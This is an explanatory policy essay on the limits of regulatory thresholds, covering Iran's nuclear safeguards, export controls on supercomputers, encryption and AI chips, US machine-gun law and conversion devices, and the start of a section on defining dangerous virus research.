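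Britain, France and Germany had meanwhile started the process of restoring the UN sanctions that the 2015 deal had lifted. The deal let any participant do this, and sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them off. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia could not use its own veto to protect Iran, as it had done for Syria over chemical weapons. Sanctions returned in late September 2025, although Iran, Russia and China disputed the move's legality. The mechanism worked as intended, but by then Iran had been breaking the limits for six years, and the restored sanctions did not bring the inspectors back.

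On 27 February 2026 the IAEA reported that it could not verify the size or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium, or whether enrichment had stopped. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* noted that talks in Geneva had ended the day before without a deal. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, and Trump said one of the main aims was to prevent an Iranian nuclear weapon. The heavy fighting wound down in April without an agreement on Iran's nuclear activities.

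Bombing had destroyed or damaged many of the things the 2015 deal counted, and nobody could count what was left. Holdren concluded in May 2026 that it was impossible to say how long Iran would need to make weapon-grade uranium, because there was no public information on how many centrifuges had survived or how much of the stockpile Iran could reach. He calculated that 1% of Iran's former centrifuges could enrich a quarter of its 60% stock to 93% in four and a half months, because Iran had already done about 98% of the separative work on that uranium. Destroying nearly all of its centrifuges would therefore not put Iran back where it was in 2016.

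In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News. In its report of 13 November, the agency said it could not conclude "that there has been no diversion of declared nuclear material from peaceful nuclear activities". This means that inspectors cannot account for the 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, or for another 8,599.6 kilograms at lower levels, as The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reported, but it is not a finding that Iran has diverted any material.

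Iran has let inspectors visit Bushehr, but argues that it does not have to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it again. The IAEA replies that nothing allows a state to suspend its safeguards agreement. Its head, Rafael Grossi, said in June that most people believed the 60% uranium was still near an enrichment plant at Isfahan. According to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, inspectors had planned to visit that plant for the first time on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. They still do not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains any nuclear material.

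## What happens to an export-control threshold when the technology improves?

The thresholds for enriched uranium are based on physics, so they don't go out of date. Governments have also tried to control exports of computers, encryption and AI chips with numerical limits, but engineers keep making machines faster. A limit that covers only a few supercomputers today may cover ordinary office machines within ten years.

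### How export control works

Export control leaves people free to make and use a technology at home but restricts who can buy it abroad. A government publishes a list of items with technical parameters, such as the accuracy of a machine tool or the speed of a chip. A company that wants to send a listed item to certain countries must apply for a licence. Officials then check who will have the item (the end user) and what they will do with it (the end use). They may refuse the licence, attach conditions or ask to inspect the item after delivery.

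Every list has gaps, so most governments add a catch-all clause. It requires a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows, or officials have warned it, that the buyer wants the item for a purpose such as a nuclear weapons programme. The clause therefore depends on the item's intended use, whereas the list relies on proxy thresholds. An exporter can't escape the clause by refusing to ask questions, because American export law treats wilful avoidance as knowledge (The Business Times, *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*).

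One country's controls do little if another country sells the same thing, so supplier countries have formed groups to coordinate.

| Group | What it covers | What members do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom (1949–1994) | Arms and advanced technology for the Soviet bloc | Any member could block another's export | Bind countries outside the group |
| Wassenaar Arrangement (since 1996) | Conventional arms and dual-use goods | Keep common lists and report sales and refusals | Overrule a member's decision to sell |
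| Australia Group (since 1985) | Ingredients and equipment for chemical and biological weapons | Keep common lists and consult before selling what another member has refused | Compel a member to refuse |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group (formed after India's 1974 test) | Nuclear material, equipment and related dual-use goods | Follow common guidelines and consult in the same way | Compel a member to refuse |

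*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the US Congress, explains how much weaker Wassenaar is than CoCom, which it replaced. A Wassenaar member that refuses a sale tells the others within 60 days, but any of them can still make the sale. CoCom had a clear common enemy, whereas Wassenaar's members include Russia. Wassenaar's members change the control lists only by consensus.

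### Computers

In the 1980s a few American and Japanese companies made nearly all the world's supercomputers. Their governments agreed in 1984 to coordinate exports, which gave them control of almost the whole supply. They worried mainly that buyers would use the machines to design nuclear weapons and other military equipment.

The United States measured computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. These were some of the limits above which an exporter needed a licence:

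| Date | Limit in MTOPS | Buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | General limit |
| 1994 | 1,500 | General limit |
| January 1996 | 2,000 (military), 7,000 (civilian) | China, Russia, India and others |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | The same group |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | The same group |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | The same group |

The limit rose nearly a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. By 2004 a new desktop computer typically reached 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least thirty times the 1992 threshold for a high-performance computer.

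As computers improved, the government increasingly based the export limit on what was widely available rather than on what was dangerous. According to *Export Controls* (2000), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, the computer industry expected machines rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001, so the government set the limit at 28,000. A study sponsored by the Defense and Commerce departments had found 172 military applications that ran on computers up to that level. In his report justifying the change, the president mentioned only 22 and did not explain how any of them would affect American security.

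Clustering, or linking many small computers to work on one problem, was an even bigger difficulty. Universities had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts that needed no licence, and GAO included a photograph of one at a research centre in India. A limit on each machine did little to stop a buyer who could get enough smaller ones. Still, officials at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory told GAO that a cluster was harder to operate than to build. A convincing simulation of a nuclear explosion also needs data from real tests, which governments guard closely, so a fast computer alone would not have helped most countries much.

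Manufacturers argued that controls only sent customers to foreign suppliers. They had a good point, but it was also in their interest to make it early. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the Stanford University study behind the 1996 increase lacked evidence that these computers were already impossible to control. For the 2002 increase, the government predicted large numbers of machines with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, according to IT World Canada's *GAO*. Itanium then sold much worse than Intel had hoped. GAO's auditors again found the increase poorly justified, although by then they agreed that the existing system didn't work.

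The United States also had trouble enforcing its controls. Russia's nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov obtained 16 IBM computers without the required licences. After two years of negotiation, Russia agreed to move them to a commercial computing centre in the same city. In January 2002 American officials had a backlog of about 700 inspections of computers sold to China, although some of these computers were by then too slow to need a licence.

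The metric, MTOPS, had also become unreliable. It depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and left out how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory, and experts found that it could misstate a machine's real performance by a factor of two. In December 2005 the Wassenaar countries agreed to replace it with adjusted peak performance. This fixed some of the errors in comparing machines, but governments had to keep raising the new limit too.

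### Encryption

Encryption export controls set their threshold by the length of the key, the secret number that unlocks a message. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. In the early 1990s the United States readily let companies export mass-market software with 40-bit keys but treated stronger products as munitions, because American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications.

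Faster computers made permitted encryption unsafe to use, whereas they made permitted computers look too weak to be worth controlling. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key by the export version of Netscape's web browser. It took eight days, using spare time on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. Banks and shops needed stronger encryption to do business online.

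Foreign encryption products were also easier to find than foreign supercomputers. In 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Software costs almost nothing to copy, and the rules did not stop people from exporting it on paper. Supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code as a book, shipped the book to Europe and scanned it there.

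The US government loosened its encryption export rules in stages. In 1996 it moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list and made 56-bit products easier to export for companies that agreed to build in a way for officials to recover keys. In 1998 it dropped that condition for 56-bit products. In January 2000 it let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a technical review. Software companies had lobbied hard for the change, and civil liberties groups had challenged the rules in court as a restriction on speech.

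The old limit weakened security long after it was lifted. Many websites still accepted the weak export keys so that older software could connect. In 2015, fifteen years after American companies became free to export stronger encryption, researchers showed that an attacker could make modern browsers use these keys and then read the traffic.

### Evasion without a better computer

A threshold set at a sensible level can also fail if exporters lie about what they are selling. From 1982 to 1984 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines that could shape very smooth submarine propellers. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the controllers. CoCom's rules banned such sales, but the sellers described the machines in the paperwork as a simpler model, so no government knew to use its CoCom veto.

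Hitori Kumagai, an employee of a trading company involved in the deal, wrote to CoCom in 1985. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denials, and the police made arrests only in 1987, after the American government had pressed the case. Congress then imposed a three-year ban on imports from the companies directly responsible. The military damage is harder to establish, because Soviet submarines had already begun to get quieter before the first machine arrived.

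The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan exploited the gaps in control lists. He had worked for a Dutch company that helped develop uranium centrifuges, and he took their designs to Pakistan in the 1970s. Pakistan then bought many of the parts separately. In 1978 it bought frequency inverters, which control the speed of electric motors, from a British company, supposedly for a textile mill. Britain added inverters to its control list only after the sale became known.

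Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. It had parts for Libya made in Malaysia, which did not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In October 2003 American and British intelligence agencies had the ship BBC China diverted to Italy, where officials found thousands of centrifuge parts on board. In 2004 the UN Security Council required every country to adopt export controls but left each to enforce its own.

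The network shortened some countries' path to a bomb, but buying the parts was not enough. Libya spent heavily, yet it lacked some of the hardest components and had not enriched any uranium when it gave up its programme in December 2003. Pakistan, with far more engineers and a much stronger reason to persist, succeeded despite years of controls.

### AI chips built to fit the limits

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. American officials had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of China, which requires raising the export limit as the best chips improve. A month before the restrictions, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said this "sliding scale" was no longer enough and that the lead should be as large as possible, which implied keeping the limit fixed.

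The main measure is now called total processing performance (TPP). For a given chip it is roughly

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

The 2022 rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sold the A100, which scored 4,992 and communicated at exactly 600. For China, it made the A800, which had the same processing power but communicated at only 400. It did much the same with the faster H100, whose Chinese version was the H800. Both Chinese versions were legal to export and still very good at training AI.

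A year later the government removed the communication test. A chip now needed a licence if it reached 4,800 TPP, or 1,600 TPP with high enough performance per square millimetre. The density test was meant to stop companies from replacing one large chip with several small ones, much as buyers had once done with clusters of computers. The new rule also covered some slower chips, starting at 2,400 TPP. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores 2,368. Its processor was far weaker than the H100's, but its memory was faster, so it was useful for running trained models.

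The 2023 rule was also too broad. It covered the RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, so Nvidia sold Chinese gamers a slightly slower version. American officials could block each redesigned AI chip only after seeing it, and by then Chinese companies had bought large numbers of them.

### Smuggling and rented chips

Some buyers evaded the rules. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The range is so wide that smuggling could have been a minor problem or the source of a large share of China's supply. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro Computer, including its co-founder, over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China, according to Reuters' *How China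 got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them*.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling. After Huang answered questions from members of Congress under oath on 1 December 2026, Representative Gregory Meeks said that Huang had acknowledged the diversion of some American AI chips to China. Some newspapers reported this as an admission about Nvidia's own products, but according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026), Meeks said that Huang had not admitted that.

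Chinese companies could also use restricted chips without importing them, because a data centre in Singapore could buy the chips without a licence and rent out their computing power over the internet. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing rule that would have covered such sales. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally replace it until November 2026.

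### The H200 reversal

The Trump administration first tightened the controls on chips for China and then loosened them. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, which cost Nvidia $5.5 billion, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). That summer it agreed to let sales resume in exchange for a share of the revenue. In December it agreed to allow the H200, which scores about 15,800 TPP, more than six times the H20's score and more than three times the 4,800 limit.

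The 4,800 limit still determined which chips needed a licence. What changed was the government's policy on granting one. A rule of January 2026 replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP. AMD's competing MI325X scores about 20,900, so once again officials seem to have drawn the line just above an existing product. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the main conditions:

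- sales to China of no more than half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use
- independent testing in the United States
- checks by the Chinese buyer on who would use the chips
- a 25% tariff when the chips passed through the United States

One argument for the change was that selling China older American chips might slow its development of its own while keeping the best American chips out of reach. The change in effect brought back the sliding scale. Some people were still concerned about the conditions. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of the prospective buyers, had commented on the draft conditions through Nvidia. It also reports that a university with close ties to the Chinese military bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on an American blacklist.

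Between December 2025 and May 2026, the United States approved nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies. But the Chinese government discouraged purchases and restricted imports. In May, Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported that Nvidia had not delivered any H200s. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August. About 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. The number of chips the United States approved is therefore much higher than the number China received.

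### The rules in December 2026

Nvidia's most advanced chips remain off limits to China. The H200 is still eligible for an export licence, but on 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips there. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reported that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of these products in the previous quarter and gave no reason for stopping.

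Since 19 November, a new American rule has required exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for American-owned customers. The rule also covers rented computing. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

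This limit applies to the total computing power such companies can use, not to each chip, and counts linked data centres together. It therefore deals with the clustering problem that GAO described in 2000. The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). About 330 of Nvidia's later B200 chips provide the same total. If the limit stays at 12 million, it will cover clusters of fewer and fewer chips, and data-centre companies will probably ask the government to raise it.

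The rule also depends on data centres knowing their customers. If a data centre won't say who owns the companies it serves, the exporter must treat the refusal as a warning sign and resolve it before selling, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A buyer could still hide behind an intermediary or split its work among unconnected sites. Congress is considering a bill to require location tracking in advanced chips. Nvidia already offers such tracking as optional software but opposes making it compulsory. Another bill would let Congress block licences for sales to China.

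### Did the chip controls slow China down?

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek is the main example for both sides. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that came close to the best American reasoning models in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek had trained the underlying model on 2,048 H800s, chips Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2022 limits. The controls' apparent failure is therefore better evidence of a badly drawn threshold than of what a Chinese company could do without good American chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed its next model after failing to train it on chips from Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer.

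Chinese demand for the H200 also suggests that Chinese chips were still less useful or harder to get. Companies paid billions of dollars for a chip two generations behind Nvidia's best, and Beijing had to restrict purchases to protect domestic suppliers. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, estimated in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. If he was right, the approvals of the following winter and spring covered more than four times as many chips as Huawei made in 2025.

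Chinese chipmakers have gained customers that Nvidia lost. Huang argues that banning American chips gives Huawei a protected market in which to improve, and that selling them would keep China dependent on American technology. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, disagrees. He thinks China will build its own chip industry anyway and that American chips would only help it in the meantime (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026). Both men have a commercial interest, since Nvidia wants the sales and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

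Amodei's argument fits the history somewhat better. China created a large national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the main controls, and its government restricted the H200 even when Washington allowed it. The controls may still have sped up the effort by making Chinese companies more willing to use domestic chips. This effect is hard to measure because smuggling, rented computing and repeated changes in American policy have prevented several years of consistently enforced controls.

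A limit on chip-making equipment may last longer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government has not let it sell any to China. The United States and Japan had similar control over supercomputers in 1984, but lost it once ordinary processors could do the same work. ASML's machines have no mass-market substitute so far, though Chinese companies are trying to build their own and have made fairly advanced chips with older equipment.

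## Why do machine gun laws struggle with parts that convert legal guns?

American machine gun law classifies guns by how they fire, rather than by a numerical limit like those on computers and AI chips, which went out of date as the machines got faster. Since 1934, Congress has defined a machine gun in nearly the same way, as a weapon that automatically fires more than one shot, without manual reloading, "by a single function of the trigger". A semiautomatic gun stays legal under this definition because it reloads itself but fires only once for each pull of the trigger.

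A law that bans machine guns but permits other guns is vulnerable to conversion, which means turning a permitted item into a prohibited one, for example by adding a part. A law that bans autonomous AI agents but permits AI tools may have the same weakness if users can turn the tools into agents.

### Tax, registry and freeze

In the 1920s gangsters began using submachine guns to rob banks and kill rivals. Congress responded with the National Firearms Act of 1934, which taxed and registered machine guns instead of banning them. Anyone making or transferring one had to pay $200, roughly the price of a new Thompson submachine gun and nearly $5,000 in today's money.

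In 1968 Congress extended the legal definition of a machine gun to include sets of parts intended for converting a gun into one, and in 1986 it extended the definition to a single such part. The part is legally a machine gun even if its owner has no gun to put it in. The 1986 law also limited civilian ownership to machine guns lawfully registered before 19 May of that year.

The registry kept by the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) listed about 2.4 million machine guns in June 2025, according to ATF's *Data & Statistics*. That total includes guns held by police forces and dealers, guns since exported, and war trophies that no longer fire. Only about 235,000 could legally pass between private owners.

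These registered guns are almost never used in crimes. ATF's director told Congress in the 1980s that their misuse was too rare to be a law-enforcement problem. The usually cited count is two homicides since 1934, one of them by a police officer in Ohio. Nobody keeps systematic figures, so there may be a few others.

The line had several advantages. Few civilians owned machine guns in 1934, so the registry started small. The freeze later pushed the price of a registered M16, the standard military rifle, to $30,000 or more. Having an unregistered machine gun can bring ten years in prison, and using one in a violent or drug crime brings at least 30. Most gun owners gave up little, because they could still buy semiautomatic rifles and pistols for hunting and self-defence. The good record of registered owners doesn't show that cheap machine guns would be harmless, because people who will pay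 $30,000 and submit their fingerprints are unusual.

### Bump stocks and *Garland v. Cargill*

A bump stock is a rifle accessory that uses recoil to bump the trigger repeatedly against the shooter's finger. According to the dissent in the Supreme Court's *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), an ordinary person can fire a semiautomatic AR-15 about 60 times a minute, and a professional sport shooter up to 180 times. With a bump stock the rate is 400 to 800, which overlaps with the M16's 700 to 950. ATF nevertheless decided on more than ten occasions that rifles with bump stocks were not machine guns.

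In October 2017 a gunman using bump stocks fired on a music festival in Las Vegas, killing 58 people and wounding more than 500. Bills to ban the devices stalled in Congress. In 2018, under the first Trump administration, ATF reinterpreted the 1934 definition of a machine gun to cover bump stocks and gave owners 90 days to destroy or surrender them. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who wanted a ban, warned that ATF had no authority to impose one and that only legislation would work. Michael Cargill, a Texas gun-shop owner, surrendered two bump stocks and sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in his favor by six votes to three.

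Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, read "function of the trigger" to mean the physical movement by which the trigger sets off a shot. In a semiautomatic rifle, the trigger has to reset before the gun can fire again, and a bump stock only makes this happen faster. Each shot therefore comes from a separate function of the trigger. Thomas added that the gun does not fire "automatically" either, because the shooter has to keep pushing it forward with the other hand.

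Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, thought that "a single function of the trigger" refers to what the shooter does to start the gun firing. Somebody with an M16 pulls the trigger and keeps pressing backward, while somebody with a bump stock pulls it and keeps pressing forward on the gun. Both get continuous fire from one act. She cited the president of the National Rifle Association (NRA), who proposed the wording in 1934 and used "a single pull of the trigger" and "a single function of the trigger" to mean the same thing.

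This history makes the dissent more convincing about what Congress intended. Even Justice Samuel Alito, who joined the majority, thought the Congress that wrote the definition would have seen no material difference between a machine gun and a semiautomatic rifle with a bump stock. But Thomas had a good argument about consistency. A skilled shooter can bump-fire an ordinary rifle without any accessory, and by the dissent's logic that rifle might be a machine gun too. Sotomayor answered that doing it by hand takes much more strength and control. She was right, but that is a difference of degree, and the 1934 definition sets no limit on how much a device can help.

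Justice Thomas pointed out that Congress could have defined machine guns by their rate of fire. That would have covered bump stocks, but the rate depends partly on who is shooting, so lawmakers would also have needed to specify a test for measuring it.

The reclassification was hard on people who had relied on ATF's earlier decisions. The Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, complains that a change of interpretation made criminals of millions of Americans. "Millions" seems too high, because ATF estimated there were at most 520,000 of the devices, and owners who gave them up in time faced no prosecution. But the basic complaint is fair, since the government had repeatedly called the devices legal.

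*Cargill* interpreted the federal statute and did not decide what the Constitution allows, so legislatures can still ban bump stocks. Congress has not done so, but several states have. *Colo. Judge Docks Challenge To Semiauto Gun Purchase Law* (Konieczny, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge dismissed a Second Amendment challenge to Colorado's ban on rapid-fire devices.

### The forced-reset settlement

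A forced-reset trigger pushes itself back into position after each shot, so a shooter who keeps pressing can fire very quickly. ATF had treated these triggers as machine guns. In *Cargill*, Sotomayor said that they feel much like an M16 to the shooter, and Cargill's own lawyer had put them among the "harder cases". They look legal under the majority's reasoning because the trigger still resets between shots. A federal judge in Texas reached that conclusion in July 2024, but a judge in New York had sided with the government in 2023.

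In May 2025 the Justice Department settled with the main manufacturer, Rare Breed Triggers. The government agreed to stop treating the company's triggers as machine guns and to return those it had seized. In exchange, the company promised not to design any for handguns. The 1934 definition doesn't distinguish between rifles and handguns, so the handgun limit came from bargaining. The settlement also ended the government's appeal in the Texas case, so the appeals court never ruled on whether the judge was right. More than a dozen states sued to stop the government from returning the triggers.

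### Small conversion devices

Small devices that convert pistols into machine guns have spread even though nobody seriously disputes that they are illegal. People often call them Glock switches, after the Austrian company whose pistols they most commonly convert. They are a clear example of the parts Congress had in mind when it passed laws in 1968 and 1986.

ATF recovered 5,454 conversion devices between 2017 and 2021, 570% more than in the previous five years, according to the gun-control group Everytown. The Justice Department later reported that annual recoveries rose 784% between 2019 and 2023, from 658 to 5,816. Some of this increase may come from better recording, because ATF added a separate tracing category for the devices in 2023, as CBS News reported. But police requests to trace crime guns of all kinds rose only 52% between 2017 and 2023, according to ATF. Gunshot sensors in Minneapolis,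 whose readings don't depend on how police classify what they seize, detected 154 rounds of automatic fire in 2020 and more than 3,000 in 2022, according to FOX 9's *1,000 'Glock switch' machine gun conversion devices seized in Hennepin Co*.

Conversion devices are still uncommon compared with crime guns. Police asked ATF to trace about 515,000 guns in 2023, nearly 90 times the number of conversion devices recovered that year. The devices are disproportionately dangerous because automatic fire from a pistol is very hard to aim. In 2021, a stray bullet from a converted gun killed Charlie Johnson, a 21-year-old student, in Minneapolis the night before his graduation.

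Many conversion devices come from overseas websites, often in China, in parcels that are easy to mislabel. In September 2024 the Justice Department announced the seizure of more than 350 web domains used to sell switches and silencers, and it set up a task force on conversion devices the same month. People in the United States also make the devices with 3D printers. In one case ATF describes, investigators found several conversion devices for AR-15 rifles along with 3D-printed gun parts. How many devices come from each source is unclear, but blocking imports would not stop the ones made domestically.

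Minnesota officials say a switch can cost as little as $10, according to CBS News' *Nearly 1,000 machine gun "switch" kits seized in Hennepin County, sheriff says*. In November 2026, the Hennepin County sheriff valued nearly 1,000 seized devices at $400,000, or about $400 each. If both figures are roughly right, a dealer can make a very large profit on each switch. Severe penalties deter sellers less when they can earn that much and police have trouble finding devices that fit in a pocket.

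The 1934 system worked by controlling a small number of factories and expensive guns, so it does little against a cheap switch that people can print at home. Prosecutors can still charge people caught with one, but the registry doesn't help investigators find the others, because people with illegal switches don't register them.

### Regulating the gun instead of the part

Some states have therefore stopped relying on bans on the device and begun to regulate the pistols it converts. ATF did something similar in 1982, when it ruled that certain semiautomatic pistols already counted as machine guns because they were so easy to convert. The rulings applied only to newly made guns, and the manufacturers responded with redesigned versions that ATF accepted as semiautomatic. Those pistols were niche products from small companies, whereas the new state laws affect some of the most popular handguns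 in America.

| State | What the law restricts | Start date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Dealers' sales of certain convertible pistols | 1 July 2026 | In force |
| Connecticut | Advertising and sale of newly made pistols that people can "readily" convert | 1 October 2026 | A judge blocked it on 30 September |
| Maryland | Making, selling, buying or transferring certain convertible pistols | 1 January 2027 | A judge refused to block it in September |

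Gun owners challenged a similar New York law in August (Edwards, 2026, *New Lawsuit Filed Against New York's Glock Ban*).

California's law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, covers pistols that have a cross-shaped trigger bar, as Glocks and similar guns do, and that can be readily converted with common household tools, according to Gun Tests' *Gun Groups Challenge New California Glock Ban*. A dealer can check for the trigger bar, but "readily" is vague. Glock says it asked Connecticut officials whether that state's law covered particular pistols and got no clear answer, Law360 reports in *Glock Says Conn. Wouldn't Clarify Convertible Pistol Sale Ban*.

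Supporters of these laws argue that stopping millions of tiny parts is hopeless, but a few manufacturers could make their pistols harder to convert. Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, sued Glock in 2024, saying a design change could prevent conversion and the company had ignored the problem. The laws also leave other pistols on sale, and Maryland lets people keep pistols they already own. Its attorney general, Anthony Brown, says police are recovering modified handguns at an increasing rate and the state has a right to protect its residents from them (CBS News' *Maryland's attorney general praises court ruling keeping state's "Glock ban" in effect*).

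Gun owners object that the laws punish them for other people's crimes. An unmodified Glock fires one shot per pull of the trigger, and the switch that converts it to automatic fire is already illegal. AmmoLand's *Maryland Defends Glock Ban by Treating Common Pistols Like Machine Guns* (2026) points out that Baltimore's own police carry Glocks. Someone buying a pistol for self-defence may have good reasons to choose the same reliable, familiar one. According to The Washington Times, Republican legislators in California argued that the law's definition was much too broad because people could in theory convert nearly all semiautomatic pistols. They also complained that the state's list of approved handguns already kept out newer Glock models, which they said were designed not to work with switches. If they were right, California had been blocking a safer design while the older one stayed on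 sale.

Much of the argument depends on whether a redesign prevents conversion. Soon after California passed its law, Glock began replacing many of its models. The company says in court filings that it has made extensive efforts to prevent conversion. Ellison says the new pistols are still quick and easy to convert, which Glock denies. A law that bans a named feature also gives manufacturers a reason to remove that feature, even if this doesn't make conversion harder. Nvidia responded similarly to export controls by reducing the one specification that had made its chips illegal to export.

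Even a very good redesign would take decades to replace the pistols that people already own. Glock made more than half a million handguns for the American market in 2021, not counting imports, according to the complaint in the Maryland case. ATF's *Firearms Commerce in the United States* shows that the country imported nearly 1.7 million handguns from Austria in fiscal year 2021, although not all of them were Glocks. States trying to control convertible pistols are starting with millions already in private hands, far more than the number of privately owned machine guns when Congress acted in 1934.

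### The court cases

In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court held that Americans have a right to keep a handgun for self-defence and that governments can't ban handguns in common use. In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), it added that gun laws must fit the country's historical tradition of regulation. Gun groups and the Trump administration say that a ban on new Glocks fails both tests. Maryland says it can treat these pistols differently because they can be converted into machine guns.

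Lower courts have disagreed so far. In July 2026 a federal judge refused the Justice Department's request to suspend California's law immediately. She didn't reach the Second Amendment question and wanted more argument on whether the department could bring the case (*Federal Judge Lets California's Glock Ban Stand*, AmmoLand, 2026). Maryland's law also survived an early challenge, but in Connecticut Judge Kari Dooley found that the state's law was probably unconstitutional. She asked why a pistol made on 30 September needed no regulation if an identical one made a day later was too dangerous to sell (Hutchison, *Federal Court Gives Connecticut Glock Ban The Heave-Ho*, 2026).

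This question is too hard on Connecticut. Legislators often exempt existing guns because taking them away would be unfair to owners and very difficult, and the federal machine gun freeze also depends on a cut-off date. The freeze has a better defence under *Heller* because machine guns are not in common use, but that is partly because the government has restricted them since 1934. A ban is much easier to defend if it takes effect before millions of people have bought the product.

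The freeze itself is under some pressure. In November 2026, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi voted nine to eight against having all its judges hear a shooting club's challenge to it (Curley, 2026, *Full 5th Circ. Won't Hear Challenge to Machine Gun Ban*). Eight judges evidently thought the question deserved another look, though they were not voting on who should win.

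Other parts of the 1934 system are no longer enforced. Congress cut the tax on silencers and short-barrelled rifles and shotguns to zero in July 2025. Because the Act rested on Congress's power to tax, a federal judge in Texas then struck down the registration rules for those items in August 2026. The administration did not appeal, and since 9 October ATF has not required owners to register them. According to The Trace's *Major Parts of the 1934 National Firearms Act Have Been Suspended*, the Act is still on the books, so a later administration could try to enforce it again. Machine guns must still be registered.

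## How do governments define virus research that is too dangerous to do?

Reviewers have to decide whether virus research is too dangerous before the experiment, when the virus may not exist yet, so they have to judge a proposal by what it is likely to produce. By contrast, an examiner can test whether a gun is a machine gun by firing it. The Biological Weapons Convention doesn't help much, because the scientists proposing these experiments have a peaceful purpose. Since 2012 the US government has tried six policies to identify the few experiments that might start a pandemic, and it is still setting up the latest one.

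### The bird flu experiments

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, found that altered H5N1 bird flu could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but hardly ever passed between people. The researchers said their work showed that the virus could become contagious among mammals, which some experts had doubted, and would help health officials recognise dangerous strains in birds.

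Other scientists feared that the altered virus might escape or that somebody might copy it. According to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, the papers caused alarm because they reported that only a few genetic changes were enough, and people with basic laboratory skills might be able to use that information.

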